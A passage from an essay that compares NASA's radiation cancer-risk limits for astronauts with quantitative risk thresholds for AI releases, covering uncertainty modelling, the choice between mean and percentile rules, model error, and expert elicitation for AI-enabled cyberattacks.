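Here m is the extra yearly death rate, r is the extra death rate per unit of gamma-ray dose after the transfer to Americans, Q is the quality factor, D is the energy absorbed per kilogram, and F is the dose-rate factor. In the example, r is 3 deaths per 1,000 people for each 1,000 mSv, Q × D is 187 mSv, and F is 1.5. This gives 0.37 extra deaths per 1,000 people, or about 1 in 2,700, at age 70. NASA repeats the calculation for every organ and every later year of life.

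Scientists can check the dose calculation against measurements. On one shuttle flight, instruments measured an effective dose of 4.1 mSv and the model gave 3.9, although the two differed by up to 23 percent for individual organs. Scientists can't check r, Q or F in the same way, because they would need records of later deaths in a large group of people exposed to cosmic rays.

### A distribution for every input

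NASA replaces each uncertain number in the formula with a range of values and a probability for each value. For the part of the risk estimate that comes from data on the survivors, Cucinotta and Durante list five such distributions from the NCRP. Values from the first four multiply the estimate and values from the last divide it, so a value of 1 leaves it unchanged.

| Source of doubt | Values the computer draws |
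|---|---|
| The survivors' doses | Bell curve around 0.84, standard deviation 0.11 |
| Chance variation in the survivors' deaths | Bell curve around 1, standard deviation 0.15 |
| Cancer deaths wrongly recorded | Bell curve around 1.1, with 90% of values between 1.02 and 1.18 |
| Transfer from Japanese to Americans | Skewed curve with mean 1, standard deviation 0.26 |
| Slow exposure (divides the estimate) | Triangle from 1 to 5, highest at 2 |

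The quality factor has its own distribution, which adds more uncertainty than any of these.

Some of the widths come from data. The width for chance variation, for example, depends on how many deaths the researchers counted. Others are based on opinion. The National Academies found that NASA set its distributions by expert judgement, and Cucinotta and Durante describe one rule that guided the choice: each curve should peak at the value the NCRP already recommended. This keeps the model consistent with official advice, but if the recommended value is badly wrong, the model will assign the true value a low probability.

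Repeated random draws from these inputs produce the risk distribution. Because the inputs multiply, the distribution extends much further above the best estimate than below it. Suppose the best estimate is 1 percent and each of three inputs could double or halve it. The risk would be 8 percent if all three are unfavourable and 0.125 percent if all three are favourable, so the estimate could be 7 percentage points too low but less than 1 point too high. Any risk estimate made by multiplying uncertain factors is lopsided in this way, including the AI estimates described below.

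### Errors that repeat on every flight

Suppose an astronaut makes four flights, each with an estimated risk of 1 percent, but the true risk per flight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent. If the computer draws a new value for each flight, the high and low values tend to cancel. The total is most often 4 percent and reaches 6 percent in only 1 of 16 simulated careers. If the same value applies to all four flights, the total is 6 percent in half of the simulated careers. The average is 4 percent in both cases, but high totals are much more common when the flights share a value.

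Each simulated career should use a single value for each biological unknown, because an iron nucleus does the same harm on an astronaut's fourth flight as on her first. Cucinotta therefore fixes the quality factor, the dose-rate factor, the survivor data and the transfer method for the whole career. He draws new values within a career only for errors in the physics, such as a wrong dose projection for one flight. These errors are so much smaller than the biological ones that treating them differently would hardly change the result.

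Combining missions does little to average out the errors in his estimates. For one year on the station at age 45, the upper confidence limit is 3 times the central estimate. Adding an earlier six-month mission at age 40 lowers the ratio only to 2.8.

The same applies to a series of AI releases. If a developer uses the same kind of safeguards on every model and is unsure how often they fail against a determined attacker, it should draw one failure rate and apply it to all the models.

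### Results, and effects the model leaves out

The figures below are for women aged 45 at the time of the main mission. The station figures come from Cucinotta's 2014 paper and the Mars figures from the 2013 paper by Cucinotta and colleagues. Except in the last row, the women have never smoked.

| Case | Central estimate of REID | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One year on the station, standard model | 0.69% | 0.11 to 2.07% |
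| With deaths from circulatory disease added | 1.03% | 0.38 to 2.37% |
| With space-radiation tumours about 25% deadlier | 0.78% | 0.13 to 2.89% |
| With space-radiation tumours about 50% deadlier | 0.87% | 0.16 to 3.9% |
| 940-day Mars mission, standard model | 3.56% | 0.51 to 8.87% |
| The same mission, with average American cancer rates | 5.32% | 0.95 to 14.3% |

Under NASA's old rule, the woman in the first row could fly because her upper confidence limit was below 3 percent. The Mars mission would have taken her to about three times that 3 percent limit. The last two rows also show how much the estimate depends on the transfer step. People who have never smoked get fewer cancers, so radiation multiplies a smaller existing risk. Using average American rates instead of never-smokers' rates raises the central estimate by half for the same radiation.

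The rows on deadlier tumours show how the estimates change if tumours caused by heavy nuclei are more likely to kill than other tumours. The standard model uses death rates from ordinary cancers and includes no uncertainty about whether those rates apply. Studies of mice and rats suggest that they may not, because the animals' tumours spread more readily after exposure to such particles. Cucinotta tried increases in deadliness of 25 and 50 percent, the range suggested by the animal studies. The larger increase raises the central estimate by only about a quarter but nearly doubles the upper limit, from 2.07 to 3.9 percent. The upper limit rises more because the extra deadliness applies only to damage from the most densely ionising particles, which matters most in the simulated careers where the computer has already drawn a high quality factor.

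Whether the woman in the first row would have passed the old rule therefore depended on an effect that the calculation left out. Her range of 0.11 to 2.07 percent covered NASA's uncertainty about the numbers in its formula, but not model error, the possibility that the formula itself was wrong.

Biologists have proposed other effects, missing from NASA's model, that could matter more. Cells hit by a particle may harm neighbouring cells that the particle missed. Zanon, Basilicata and colleagues (2026) report in *Space Radiation and Cancer Risk in Astronauts* that including this effect raised the projected risk of fatal cancer two- to fourfold for a year-long lunar mission and a 500-day mission to Phobos, a moon of Mars. They also describe an attempt to combine several rival models of each biological step. The combined result agreed with NASA's model near the middle of the distribution but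 diverged substantially at the upper 95 percent level. In 2013 there was also no method for quantifying harm to the brain.

Some errors probably make the model overstate the risk. Chancellor, Blue and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations in predicting the space radiation health risk for exploration astronauts*, point out that laboratories usually expose animals to a single type of particle, and often deliver a whole mission's dose at once or in quick succession. The animals also differ from people in their sensitivity to radiation. Chancellor and colleagues think that the usual assumptions about where particles deposit their energy overstate the damage from some exposures. The model could therefore be too pessimistic about one effect and too optimistic about another. But accounting for the omissions that researchers have quantified mostly raises the estimated risk.

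NASA knew that its model was incomplete. According to the National Academies, NASA looked at the 97.5th percentile partly to allow for unknown risks other than cancer, such as heart disease. By Cucinotta's figures, the risk from a year on the station was 2.37 percent with circulatory disease included, which the margin covered. The margin was too narrow if tumours were 50 percent deadlier. A margin calculated from known uncertainties will cover an unknown effect only by luck, because the sizes of the two are unrelated.

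A developer can easily copy Cucinotta's test by listing the effects its own estimate leaves out, making a plausible assumption about each, and publishing how far the upper limit moves. It could assume, for instance, that thieves copy the model's weights within a year, or that safeguards fail twice as often in other languages. Neither assumption has to be likely, but if either one alone takes the risk over the threshold, the developer should investigate it before release.

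### What an AI developer has in place of these inputs

Records of past harm are the nearest equivalent to the data on bomb survivors, but records of harm from AI are limited. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main collections, such as the AI Incident Database, depend on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. Older records can be more useful. For example, police, insurers and security companies have some information about losses from cyberattacks before criminals had AI. A developer can start from such a baseline, or from the history of epidemics, and estimate how much AI would increase the harm. There is no such baseline for an AI system that escapes human control.

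Evaluations, which test what a model can do, resemble NASA's dose measurements. A developer can run them before release and repeat them on every new model. But the developer must still estimate harm from the test scores, as NASA must estimate cancer risk from a dose. Ziosi and colleagues explain that researchers still struggle to predict real-world effects from test results, partly because real tasks have vague goals and complicated surroundings that tests can't easily reproduce. Few evaluations involve enough human participants to show how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The step from score to harm therefore corresponds to NASA's quality factor and probably contributes most of the uncertainty.

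A scenario risk model supplies the formula by setting out the steps through which an AI model's ability could lead to harm, so that someone can estimate each step separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe several from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the stages of a cyberattack that hold attackers back, and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of getting past them. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from aerospace and nuclear safety, working forward from what a model can do and backward from the harm.

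Where records and tests can't supply an estimate, a developer has to ask people for one. It can ask for the overall probability, as the 2023 survey of AI experts did for human extinction, but such a figure doesn't show which step the respondents disagree about. It can instead ask about one step at a time. A panel can also include forecasters with a good record of predicting world events, who tend to be better than specialists at expressing doubt as a number. But their record comes from questions that were settled within a few years, so it is weaker evidence of how well they can predict disasters that have never occurred.

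### An estimate for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The French non-profit SaferAI led an attempt to put all of these pieces together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. They applied the method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In each scenario, the expected yearly loss is a product of four factors:

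loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances that an attacker gets into the network, avoids detection, reaches the valuable data and so on. The researchers first estimated every factor without AI, using reports on past attacks and reviews by specialists. They then asked how an AI system of a given ability would change each estimate. Because the formula multiplies its four factors, the expected loss would nearly triple if AI raised each one by 30 percent.

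The researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to describe the AI's ability, and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For example, an expert would be asked to imagine an AI that could solve a particular task and everything easier, and then estimate how many criminal groups would use it for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons online, in a conversation led by experienced forecasters, and revised their answers.

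Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of ability, one scenario could require 50 sets of answers from each person, and the process takes weeks or months. The human panel therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

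The simulation handles shared errors much as NASA's does. In each run, the computer picks one expert and uses that person's estimates for every factor, because someone who overestimates the number of attackers may well overestimate the damage too. If it combined one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage, their biases would partly cancel and the total would look more certain than it is.

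The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. Their estimates of these quantities also varied more as the imagined AI became more capable. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a loss has no upper limit. The disagreement is still a problem for a catastrophe threshold, because the size of the damage determines whether an event counts as a catastrophe.

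The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The researchers scored how closely the width of each expert's ranges matched the distance between their best guesses and the group's, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore confident even when their guesses were far from the group's. They might still have been right, because the scale only compares experts with one another.

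For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human panel expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, halving three of them makes the total an eighth as large. The human results also had a long upper tail, with a mean higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so the choice between a mean and a percentile matters as much here as it did for NASA.

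The simulated experts' estimates showed the AI of October 2025 raising the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowering it in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies. Their explanation for the decreases was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the mean. At least part of the apparent fall in risk was therefore an artefact of the method.

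The estimates for the eight scenarios that had no human panel deserve little weight, because five roles played by the same model are not five independent opinions. The roles agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but that may only show that they share the same mistakes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Even with perfect inputs, the study would not show whether a model met a threshold for catastrophic harm, because it estimates the average loss per year. An average of $10 million could mean that criminals steal about that much every year, or that each year has a 1 percent chance of a single attack costing $1 billion. Only the second case would count as a catastrophic risk under California's definition. A developer would also have to estimate how the losses divide into incidents.

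### Whether the methods of older industries transfer

Some people who work on AI policy doubt that estimates of this kind can support a limit. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants saw two obstacles to copying those industries' numerical thresholds. The most advanced AI systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to work out what risks they could pose. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

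NASA's experience supports that reply as far as novelty goes. Its advisers recommended a 3 percent limit in 1989, when nobody had human data on heavy nuclei. Nobody has such data now either, but the estimates have improved. According to Zanon and colleagues, a 1995 calculation put the uncertainty for a year in deep space at between 4-fold and 15-fold. Recent versions of NASA's model put it at about threefold, although that figure excludes the damage to neighbouring cells.

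Outside criticism helped NASA revise its risk model. NASA had the National Academies evaluate a new version of the model that it described in 2011. Because NASA had written down its value for the dose-rate factor, the reviewers could recommend a better one. The 2009 distribution for the factor peaked at 2, and Cucinotta cites the Academies' advice as one reason the later model used 1.5, a change that raises the estimated risk of solid tumours by a third.

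Murray and colleagues defend their own numbers in the same way. They admit that the estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing them lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a rating such as "high" or "moderate" does not. For example, the ranges behind the two scenarios in which risk appeared to fall are explicit, so a critic can see that a missing tail lowered the mean and can ask for a new estimate.

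The point about constant change is harder to answer. Cosmic rays do not change from one decade to the next, so a 1985 experiment on mice could still inform NASA's quality factor in 2014. A study of what AI could do in October 2025 was out of date within months. Murray and colleagues deal with this by tying their estimates to test tasks instead of a named model. When a new model appears, a developer can run the tests and look up the estimated risk for that level of ability. This works until models can solve every task in the set. It also assumes that the rest of the world stays the same, but companies improve their defences and criminals, unlike cosmic rays, respond by changing their targets.

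The generality of AI systems creates a different problem, because a developer can't list every scenario in which a system might cause harm. Its total risk estimate includes only the scenarios someone has thought of. NASA's cancer figure similarly left out heart disease, but doctors at least had a list of the organs that radiation could damage. A developer can state which scenarios its estimate covers and reserve part of its risk threshold for the others.

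Developers could check their forecasts much sooner than NASA can. An astronaut's tumour may take 30 years to appear, but losses from ransomware become visible within a year or so. A developer could compare those losses with its forecast and correct the factors that were wrong. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards already call for this kind of comparison. The records would be incomplete, since many victims don't disclose attacks and failed attacks often leave no trace. But even a few years of comparisons would test cyber estimates in a way that NASA's biological inputs have never been tested.

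An explicit number can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score may hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and participants in Paris added that it can conceal the value judgements behind a threshold. These are good arguments against publishing a single figure, but much weaker ones against publishing a range with its assumptions and the experts' disagreements, which show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

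How much confidence a developer can claim in its risk estimate should depend on the hazard. For cybercrime, it has records, repeatable tests and a chance to learn from its mistakes. For an engineered epidemic, it has some history and some tests, but it can't wait for an epidemic to show whether its forecast was right. For loss of control, every important input would be somebody's opinion. The risk may still be worth estimating, but the developer should publish each expert's answer separately, because an average would make these opinions look like a measurement.

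## Choosing the confidence level

When a risk estimate is a range, part of it can fall below the limit and part above, so a developer has to say which value in the range must meet the limit. Until 2022 NASA used a value near the top. It now uses the mean, and that change roughly tripled the dose a 35-year-old woman may receive, although the risk limit stayed at 3 percent. The choice matters even more for AI, because a tolerable probability of catastrophe is so small that the chance of a mistake in the risk model can be greater than the probability the model calculates.

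### The rule NASA used until 2022

Let R stand for an astronaut's true REID, which nobody knows. NASA's old rule was

P(R ≤ 3%) ≥ 0.975

In words, NASA had to be at least 97.5 percent sure that the astronaut's true risk was no higher than 3 percent.

The standard's "95 percent" described an interval whose upper end is the 97.5th percentile, but a reader could easily have used the 95th percentile instead, which is lower.

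If a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that results from multiplying many uncertain factors, has a 97.5th percentile three times its median, its 95th percentile is about 2.5 times the median. Reading the same wording as the 95th percentile could therefore have allowed an astronaut about a fifth more radiation. An AI developer can avoid the ambiguity by naming the percentile.

On many missions the top of NASA's range was about three times the central estimate, so NASA could keep the top below 3 percent by keeping the central estimate below about 1 percent, which it used as its administrative limit. This shortcut was unreliable when the ratio was higher than three. The National Academies reproduce a 2006 calculation for a 40-year-old woman on a 180-day lunar mission. Her central estimate is 0.82 percent, but the top of her range is 3.0 percent, 3.7 times as high. She had some allowance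 left under the administrative limit but none under the full rule.

### What uncertainty cost in flight time

Under the old rule, an astronaut lost flight time whenever scientists were unsure how harmful the radiation was. In Cucinotta's estimate for a woman of 45 who spends a year on the space station, the central value is 0.69 percent and the upper limit is 2.07 percent. If her risk grows in proportion to her time in space, the width of the range determines how long she can stay:

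| Upper limit as a multiple of the central estimate | Time on the station before the upper limit reaches 3% |
|---|---|
| 3 (Cucinotta's estimate) | 17 months |
| 2 | 26 months |
| 1.5 | 35 months |
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 52 months |

The 17 months agree well with *Personalized Cancer Risk Assessments for Space Radiation Exposures* (Locke and Weil, 2016), which put the old limit at about 18 months on the station for women and 24 for men when cosmic rays are strongest. The radiation she receives each month is the same in every row of the table, so uncertainty alone reduced the time she could spend in space by about two-thirds.

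NASA's 2010 report *Space Radiation Cancer Risk Projections and Uncertainties* states that these uncertainties "greatly limit space mission lengths". The agency could regain some of that time by funding experiments to reduce them. For a 35-year-old woman, Slaba and colleagues give an upper bound of 2.9 times the mean in the 2020 version of NASA's model and 2.5 times in the 2025 version. If the mean risk per unit of exposure were unchanged, this narrower range would have allowed her about 16 percent more exposure under the old rule, but it allows no extra exposure under the present one.

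Research can also cut flight time under either rule, for example by showing that heavy nuclei are more harmful than expected. But if scientists expect an experiment to raise their mean estimate, they should raise it now. New evidence therefore leaves the mean about where it was on average, but it usually narrows the range. As a result, NASA could expect research to increase the allowed flight time when the limit applied to the top of the range, and it can expect a much smaller increase now that the limit applies to the mean.

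### Why NASA changed to the mean

NASA considered the median, the 75th percentile and the 95th percentile before it proposed the mean. The National Academies list the arguments for the mean: it represents the exposure an astronaut can expect, it is more stable than a percentile, a wider audience can understand it, and it could be a better basis for decisions. NASA's simulations also estimate the mean more precisely than the 97.5th percentile.

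The argument about stability is a good one. When Cucinotta assumed that tumours from space radiation were 50 percent deadlier, the central estimate rose by about a quarter, while the upper confidence limit nearly doubled. An agency that plans missions a decade ahead does not want its radiation limit to change that much whenever researchers revise an assumption based on mice.

NASA also wanted to treat men and women alike. "The old radiation standards were very restrictive for women astronauts," said Amy Berrington de González, a member of the Academies' committee, in Healio's *New NASA radiation exposure limit would bring equality to female, male astronauts* (2021). The committee pointed out that NASA could have set a single limit without using the mean, by basing it on a 35-year-old woman and keeping the 97.5th percentile. Her limit would then have stayed the same, and the limit for a 55-year-old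 man would have fallen to match it. That would have been severely restrictive, because everyone would have reached the limit after about two six-month stays on the space station. NASA used the mean because it also wanted to raise the limit.

Whether women needed the higher limit is disputed. Cucinotta and colleagues found that the old rule would have excluded women from hardly any of the flights likely in the following 10 to 15 years. The National Academies cite NASA scientists who thought it could be hard to keep experienced astronauts, and young women chosen for lunar missions, below the old limit. Both agree that a Mars mission would have put every astronaut over the old limit.

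### How much more risk the new rule allows

According to the National Academies, the change raised the allowable dose about threefold for a 35-year-old woman and 1.5-fold for a 55-year-old man. The same chapter lists the old limits as 120 mSv for the woman and 400 mSv for the man. The new limit of 600 mSv is 1.5 times the man's old limit, but it is five times the woman's, not three.

The 120 mSv figure is probably wrong. The chapter also gives the old limit for a woman of 30 as about 180 mSv, and since the limits rose with age, the limit for a woman of 35 should have been higher than that. The 2020 version of NASA's model supports a higher figure. It gives her an upper bound of 8.7 percent at 541 mSv, and scaling the dose down until the upper bound is 3 percent gives about 190 mSv. On that basis, her limit rose by a factor of 3.2. The limit for a man of 60 fell from about 700 to 600 mSv.

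The new rule also allows a much higher chance that an astronaut's true risk exceeds 3 percent. The old rule capped that chance at 2.5 percent. Under the new one, it is roughly 40 percent for a woman whose mean risk is exactly 3 percent, if her risk distribution is lognormal and has the upper bound of 7.5 percent that Slaba and colleagues calculate.

The committee acknowledged that NASA would be accepting a higher level of risk under the same 3 percent, and that this seemed to conflict with the agency's duty to minimise harm. It still recommended the mean, and asked NASA to publish the ethical reasoning behind the decision. It also noted that NASA could have used the mean and still given astronauts more protection by lowering the limit to, for example, 1 percent. That would have been close to the old working limit, and would have allowed about 200 mSv. Werneth, Patel and colleagues (2024),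 who work mostly at NASA, write in *Considering clonal hematopoiesis of indeterminate potential in space radiation risk analysis* that the new limit brings "a large increase in accepted radiation-induced health risks".

### The critics' case for the upper limit

Cucinotta and colleagues objected to the proposal in 2021, before NASA adopted it. They argued that the upper limit protects astronauts when scientists revise their estimates. If researchers discovered that cosmic rays were twice as harmful as they had thought, a woman who had stopped flying at a mean risk of 1 percent would have a risk of 2 percent, still below the limit. A woman who had stopped at 3 percent would have a risk of 6 percent, and her exposure could not be undone. The worry is realistic because NASA's estimates did rise substantially after 1970.

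They also objected that a single dose limit counts every millisievert equally. Scientists understand solar protons much better than heavy nuclei, so 600 mSv of protons carries a narrower range of risk than 600 mSv of cosmic rays. Aluminium shielding adds uncertainty because it produces more neutrons than water or plastic does, and scientists are very unsure how much harm neutrons cause. Under the old rule, a mission planner gained flight time by choosing a shield whose effects scientists understood well, but a limit in millisieverts removes that advantage.

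The mean itself may be wrong. Cucinotta and colleagues write that newer versions of their model suggest the risk at 600 mSv could be much higher than 3 percent for a 35-year-old woman. NASA's 2025 model puts it slightly below 3 percent. One reason for the difference is that some versions of Cucinotta's model include harm to cells near those a particle hits, while NASA's does not.

The critics described the 600 mSv limit as based on a median risk of 3 percent, when it was based on the mean. This made the proposal sound laxer than it was, because the mean is above the median in a distribution skewed toward high values, so a limit on the mean is stricter. For a lognormal distribution whose upper limit is three times its median, the mean is about 17 percent above the median. The same mistake could be far more serious for AI, because the range of uncertainty is so much wider. *Some thoughts on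 Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that such estimates may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much research. If the upper limit is 100 times the median, the mean of a lognormal distribution is about 16 times the median. A developer that published its median estimate as "the risk" would then understate the probability of catastrophe by a factor of about 16.

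### Why the mean is the probability that matters

The probability of a catastrophe, given everything the developer knows, is the mean of the risk distribution. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2 percent risk. The probability of a catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 percent, or 1 percent, the same as for a model with a known risk of exactly 1 percent. Someone who had to release one of the two models today, and cared only about avoiding a catastrophe, would have no reason to prefer either.

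A percentile rule can favour the more dangerous of two models. Suppose the 97.5th percentile of a model's estimated risk of catastrophe must not exceed 1.5 percent. Model A has a known risk of 1.4 percent, so it passes. Model B has a 90 percent chance of having a 0.1 percent risk and a 10 percent chance of having a 2 percent risk. Its 97.5th percentile is 2 percent, so it fails, even though its overall probability of catastrophe is 0.29 percent, about a fifth of Model A's.

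That error is at least on the cautious side, since the developer holds back a model it could have released. The opposite error is worse. A rule about the 97.5th percentile places no restriction on the highest 2.5 percent of the distribution, which could contain anything. For NASA this hardly mattered. Even if the whole of that 2.5 percent had represented certain death, the mean could not have exceeded

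0.975 × 3% + 0.025 × 100% = 5.4%,

which is less than twice the limit. If an AI developer applies the same percentile to a limit of 1 in 100,000, the mean could be as high as 2.5 percent, or 2,500 times the limit. NASA's rule worked because the probability it ignored was about the same size as the limit. Nobody would propose a limit of 3 percent for a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, so a developer who copies the percentile loses the feature that made it safe.

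If the developer chose a much higher percentile, one that leaves out only a millionth of the distribution, its value would depend almost entirely on the curve used to model the distribution. No panel of experts can judge whether that curve is right so far out.

### When the risk model may be wrong

Suppose a developer sets its limit at 1 in 100,000 for each release, and its risk model gives a probability of 1 in 200,000. The staff think there is a 2 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, perhaps because it omits an important way for the AI system to cause harm. If it is badly wrong, they put the risk at 1 in 100.

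Out of 1,000 equally likely results, 980 are then 1 in 200,000 and 20 are 1 in 100. The 975th is 1 in 200,000, so the release passes under the percentile rule with a margin of two. The mean is

0.98 × 1/200,000 + 0.02 × 1/100 = 0.000205,

or about 1 in 4,900. That is 20 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 2 percent chance that the model is wrong.

The result under each rule depends on how much the staff doubt the model:

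| Chance that the model is wrong | 97.5th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 (passes) | 1 in 100,000 (just passes) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 (passes) | 1 in 67,000 (fails) |
| 2% | 1 in 200,000 (passes) | 1 in 4,900 (fails) |
| 2.4% | 1 in 200,000 (passes) | 1 in 4,100 (fails) |
| 2.6% | 1 in 100 (fails) | 1 in 3,800 (fails) |

Between the last two rows the percentile becomes 2,000 times larger, although the staff's doubt has barely changed. A manager who wanted the release to go ahead would only have to persuade them to lower it from 2.6 to 2.4 percent. The mean rises steadily, and the developer can meet the limit only if the chance that the model is wrong is at most about 1 in 2,000.

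Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this problem. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the answer is really the probability on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The expert's calculation gives only P(X given A), the 1 in 200,000 in the example. When that number is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument, it is a poor guide to the real risk. Such flaws occur even in careful work. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

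Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and conclude that its risks are larger than the official estimates, though not necessarily large. If a safety proof contains a mistake, the collider is no more dangerous than it seemed before the proof. The developer therefore needs to justify separately its assumption that the risk is 1 in 100 if the model is wrong. If the staff thought the risk in that case was 1 in 10,000, the release would pass even with a 2 percent chance of error.

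### How a developer could meet the limit

Refining the risk model's estimate would hardly help, because even if the estimate were zero, the developer could accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was wrong. The developer has to reduce either the chance of a serious mistake or the harm it would cause.

A good forecasting record can't show that the chance of a mistake is as low as 1 in 2,000. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the developer would need about 6,000 comparable forecasts without a serious failure to be 95 percent confident of that, and no AI company will release that many models.

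Separate lines of argument are more promising. Suppose the developer has two arguments for the low risk, each sufficient on its own and each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, and the release passes. The physicists at Brookhaven had something like this, with one argument from cosmic rays and another from nuclear theory. But if the same team bases both arguments on the same test results, their errors are more likely to occur together. If a flaw in the first argument means even a 10 percent chance of a flaw in the second, the chance that both are wrong rises to 1 in 500, and the mean is two and a half times the limit.

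NASA has tried to include this kind of doubt in its calculation. *How certain are we?*, by Simonsen and Slaba, extended the cancer model to cover competing formulas as well as uncertain numbers within one formula. Weather forecasters use the same technique, called an ensemble. Work on the 2025 model drew on a framework of 378 formulas for how harm rises with dose. An ensemble reduces the danger of relying on one bad formula, but it covers only the possibilities its designers include. For the final quality factor, Slaba and colleagues used a simplified ensemble that left out harm to neighbouring cells. An AI developer could average over a dozen risk models and still need a separate allowance for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

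Reducing the harm from a mistake may be easier than ruling the mistake out. With a 2 percent chance that its risk model is wrong, the developer in the example would meet the limit if the risk in that case were about 1 in 3,900 instead of 1 in 100. Safeguards that don't depend on the risk model could help, such as releasing the system to a few thousand customers first and keeping the ability to shut it down. The developer gives up that protection if it publishes the AI model's weights.

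### What a percentile adds

The mean also has a weakness, since it can depend almost entirely on a guess. If one evaluator puts the chance of a flawed model at 2 percent and another at 0.1 percent, their means differ about fourteenfold, and no experiment will soon show who is right. Their 97.5th percentiles are the same. NASA found the mean more stable than the percentile because its estimates had no rare but enormous values, but for AI the percentile may be more stable. However, it is stable here only because it leaves out the possibility of a flawed model, which the evaluators disagree about and which accounts for most of the risk.

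A better argument for a percentile is that companies estimate the risk of their own products and profit from a low answer. If a company underestimates a model's risk by half, a rule about the mean allows twice the intended risk, while a rule that keeps the top of the range below the limit may still leave enough room for the error. A lower limit on the mean would give the same protection, but a percentile also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, as the old rule did for NASA, because a narrower range is easier to keep below the limit.

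A developer that uses the mean should still consider the width of the range if it can delay release. If two more months of testing would show whether the model that is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2 percent risk is safe, the developer should run the tests and release the model only if it is. More testing would not help in the same way with a model known to carry a 1 percent risk. The range can therefore show whether a delay is worthwhile, even though it doesn't change today's probability of catastrophe.

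A developer that uses only one test should use the mean, with an explicit allowance for model error. Testing the 97.5th percentile as well would catch different cases. For the lognormal distribution whose 97.5th percentile is 100 times its median, a limit on that percentile is about six times stricter than the same limit on the mean. For the flawed risk model in the example, the mean exceeds the limit but the percentile does not. The developer could require both to be below the limit and publish both figures, so that outsiders can see which was closer to it.

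An organization that sets a risk threshold for AI deployment should choose the statistic along with the number, and convert the number if it ever changes the statistic. NASA kept its limit at 3 percent when it moved from the 97.5th percentile to the mean, so a casual reader could think that the level of protection had stayed the same. In the agency's 2020 model, a 35-year-old woman with a mean risk of 3 percent has a risk of about 8.7 percent at the 97.5th percentile.

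## Turning the limit into a check before each release

NASA converts its 3 percent risk limit into radiation doses because engineers choosing the thickness of a hull need a quantity they can calculate or measure. AI developers use capability thresholds for the same reason, but a test score is much weaker evidence of harm than a radiation dose is of cancer.

### From a probability to a dosimeter

Before each flight, NASA adds the astronaut's past doses to the dose it projects for the mission, and the total has to stay below 600 mSv. During the flight, the astronaut wears a dosimeter, and other instruments monitor the cabin. NASA also requires an alarm that alerts the crew and the ground when the dose rate passes a preset level. The alarm matters most in a solar storm, when an astronaut on a spacewalk may have about two hours to get back behind shielding.

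Engineers design a spacecraft years before anyone picks its crew, so they can't know how much of the 600 mSv career limit each astronaut will have left. NASA therefore gives them a daily limit. If a craft will house people for more than 60 days, their dose from cosmic rays must stay below 1.3 mSv a day in free space and 0.9 mSv a day on the surface of a moon or planet. Engineers show that a design meets the limit by calculating the dose, assuming the strong cosmic rays of 2009 and estimating how long the crew will spend in each part of the craft.

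NASA based these daily figures on what shielding can achieve, not on the 3 percent. Without shielding, the dose in free space is 1.5 mSv a day, and a practical hull cuts it by about 15 percent. Thickening an already thick hull barely lowers the dose and can even raise it. At 1.3 mSv a day, a first-time astronaut would reach the career limit of 600 mSv after about 460 days, compared with 400 days without shielding. A craft could therefore meet its daily limit all the way to Mars and back while its crew went far over the career limit. Similarly, an AI company that promises only to use the best available safeguards may do everything feasible and still run too high a risk.

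### What a single dose limit leaves out

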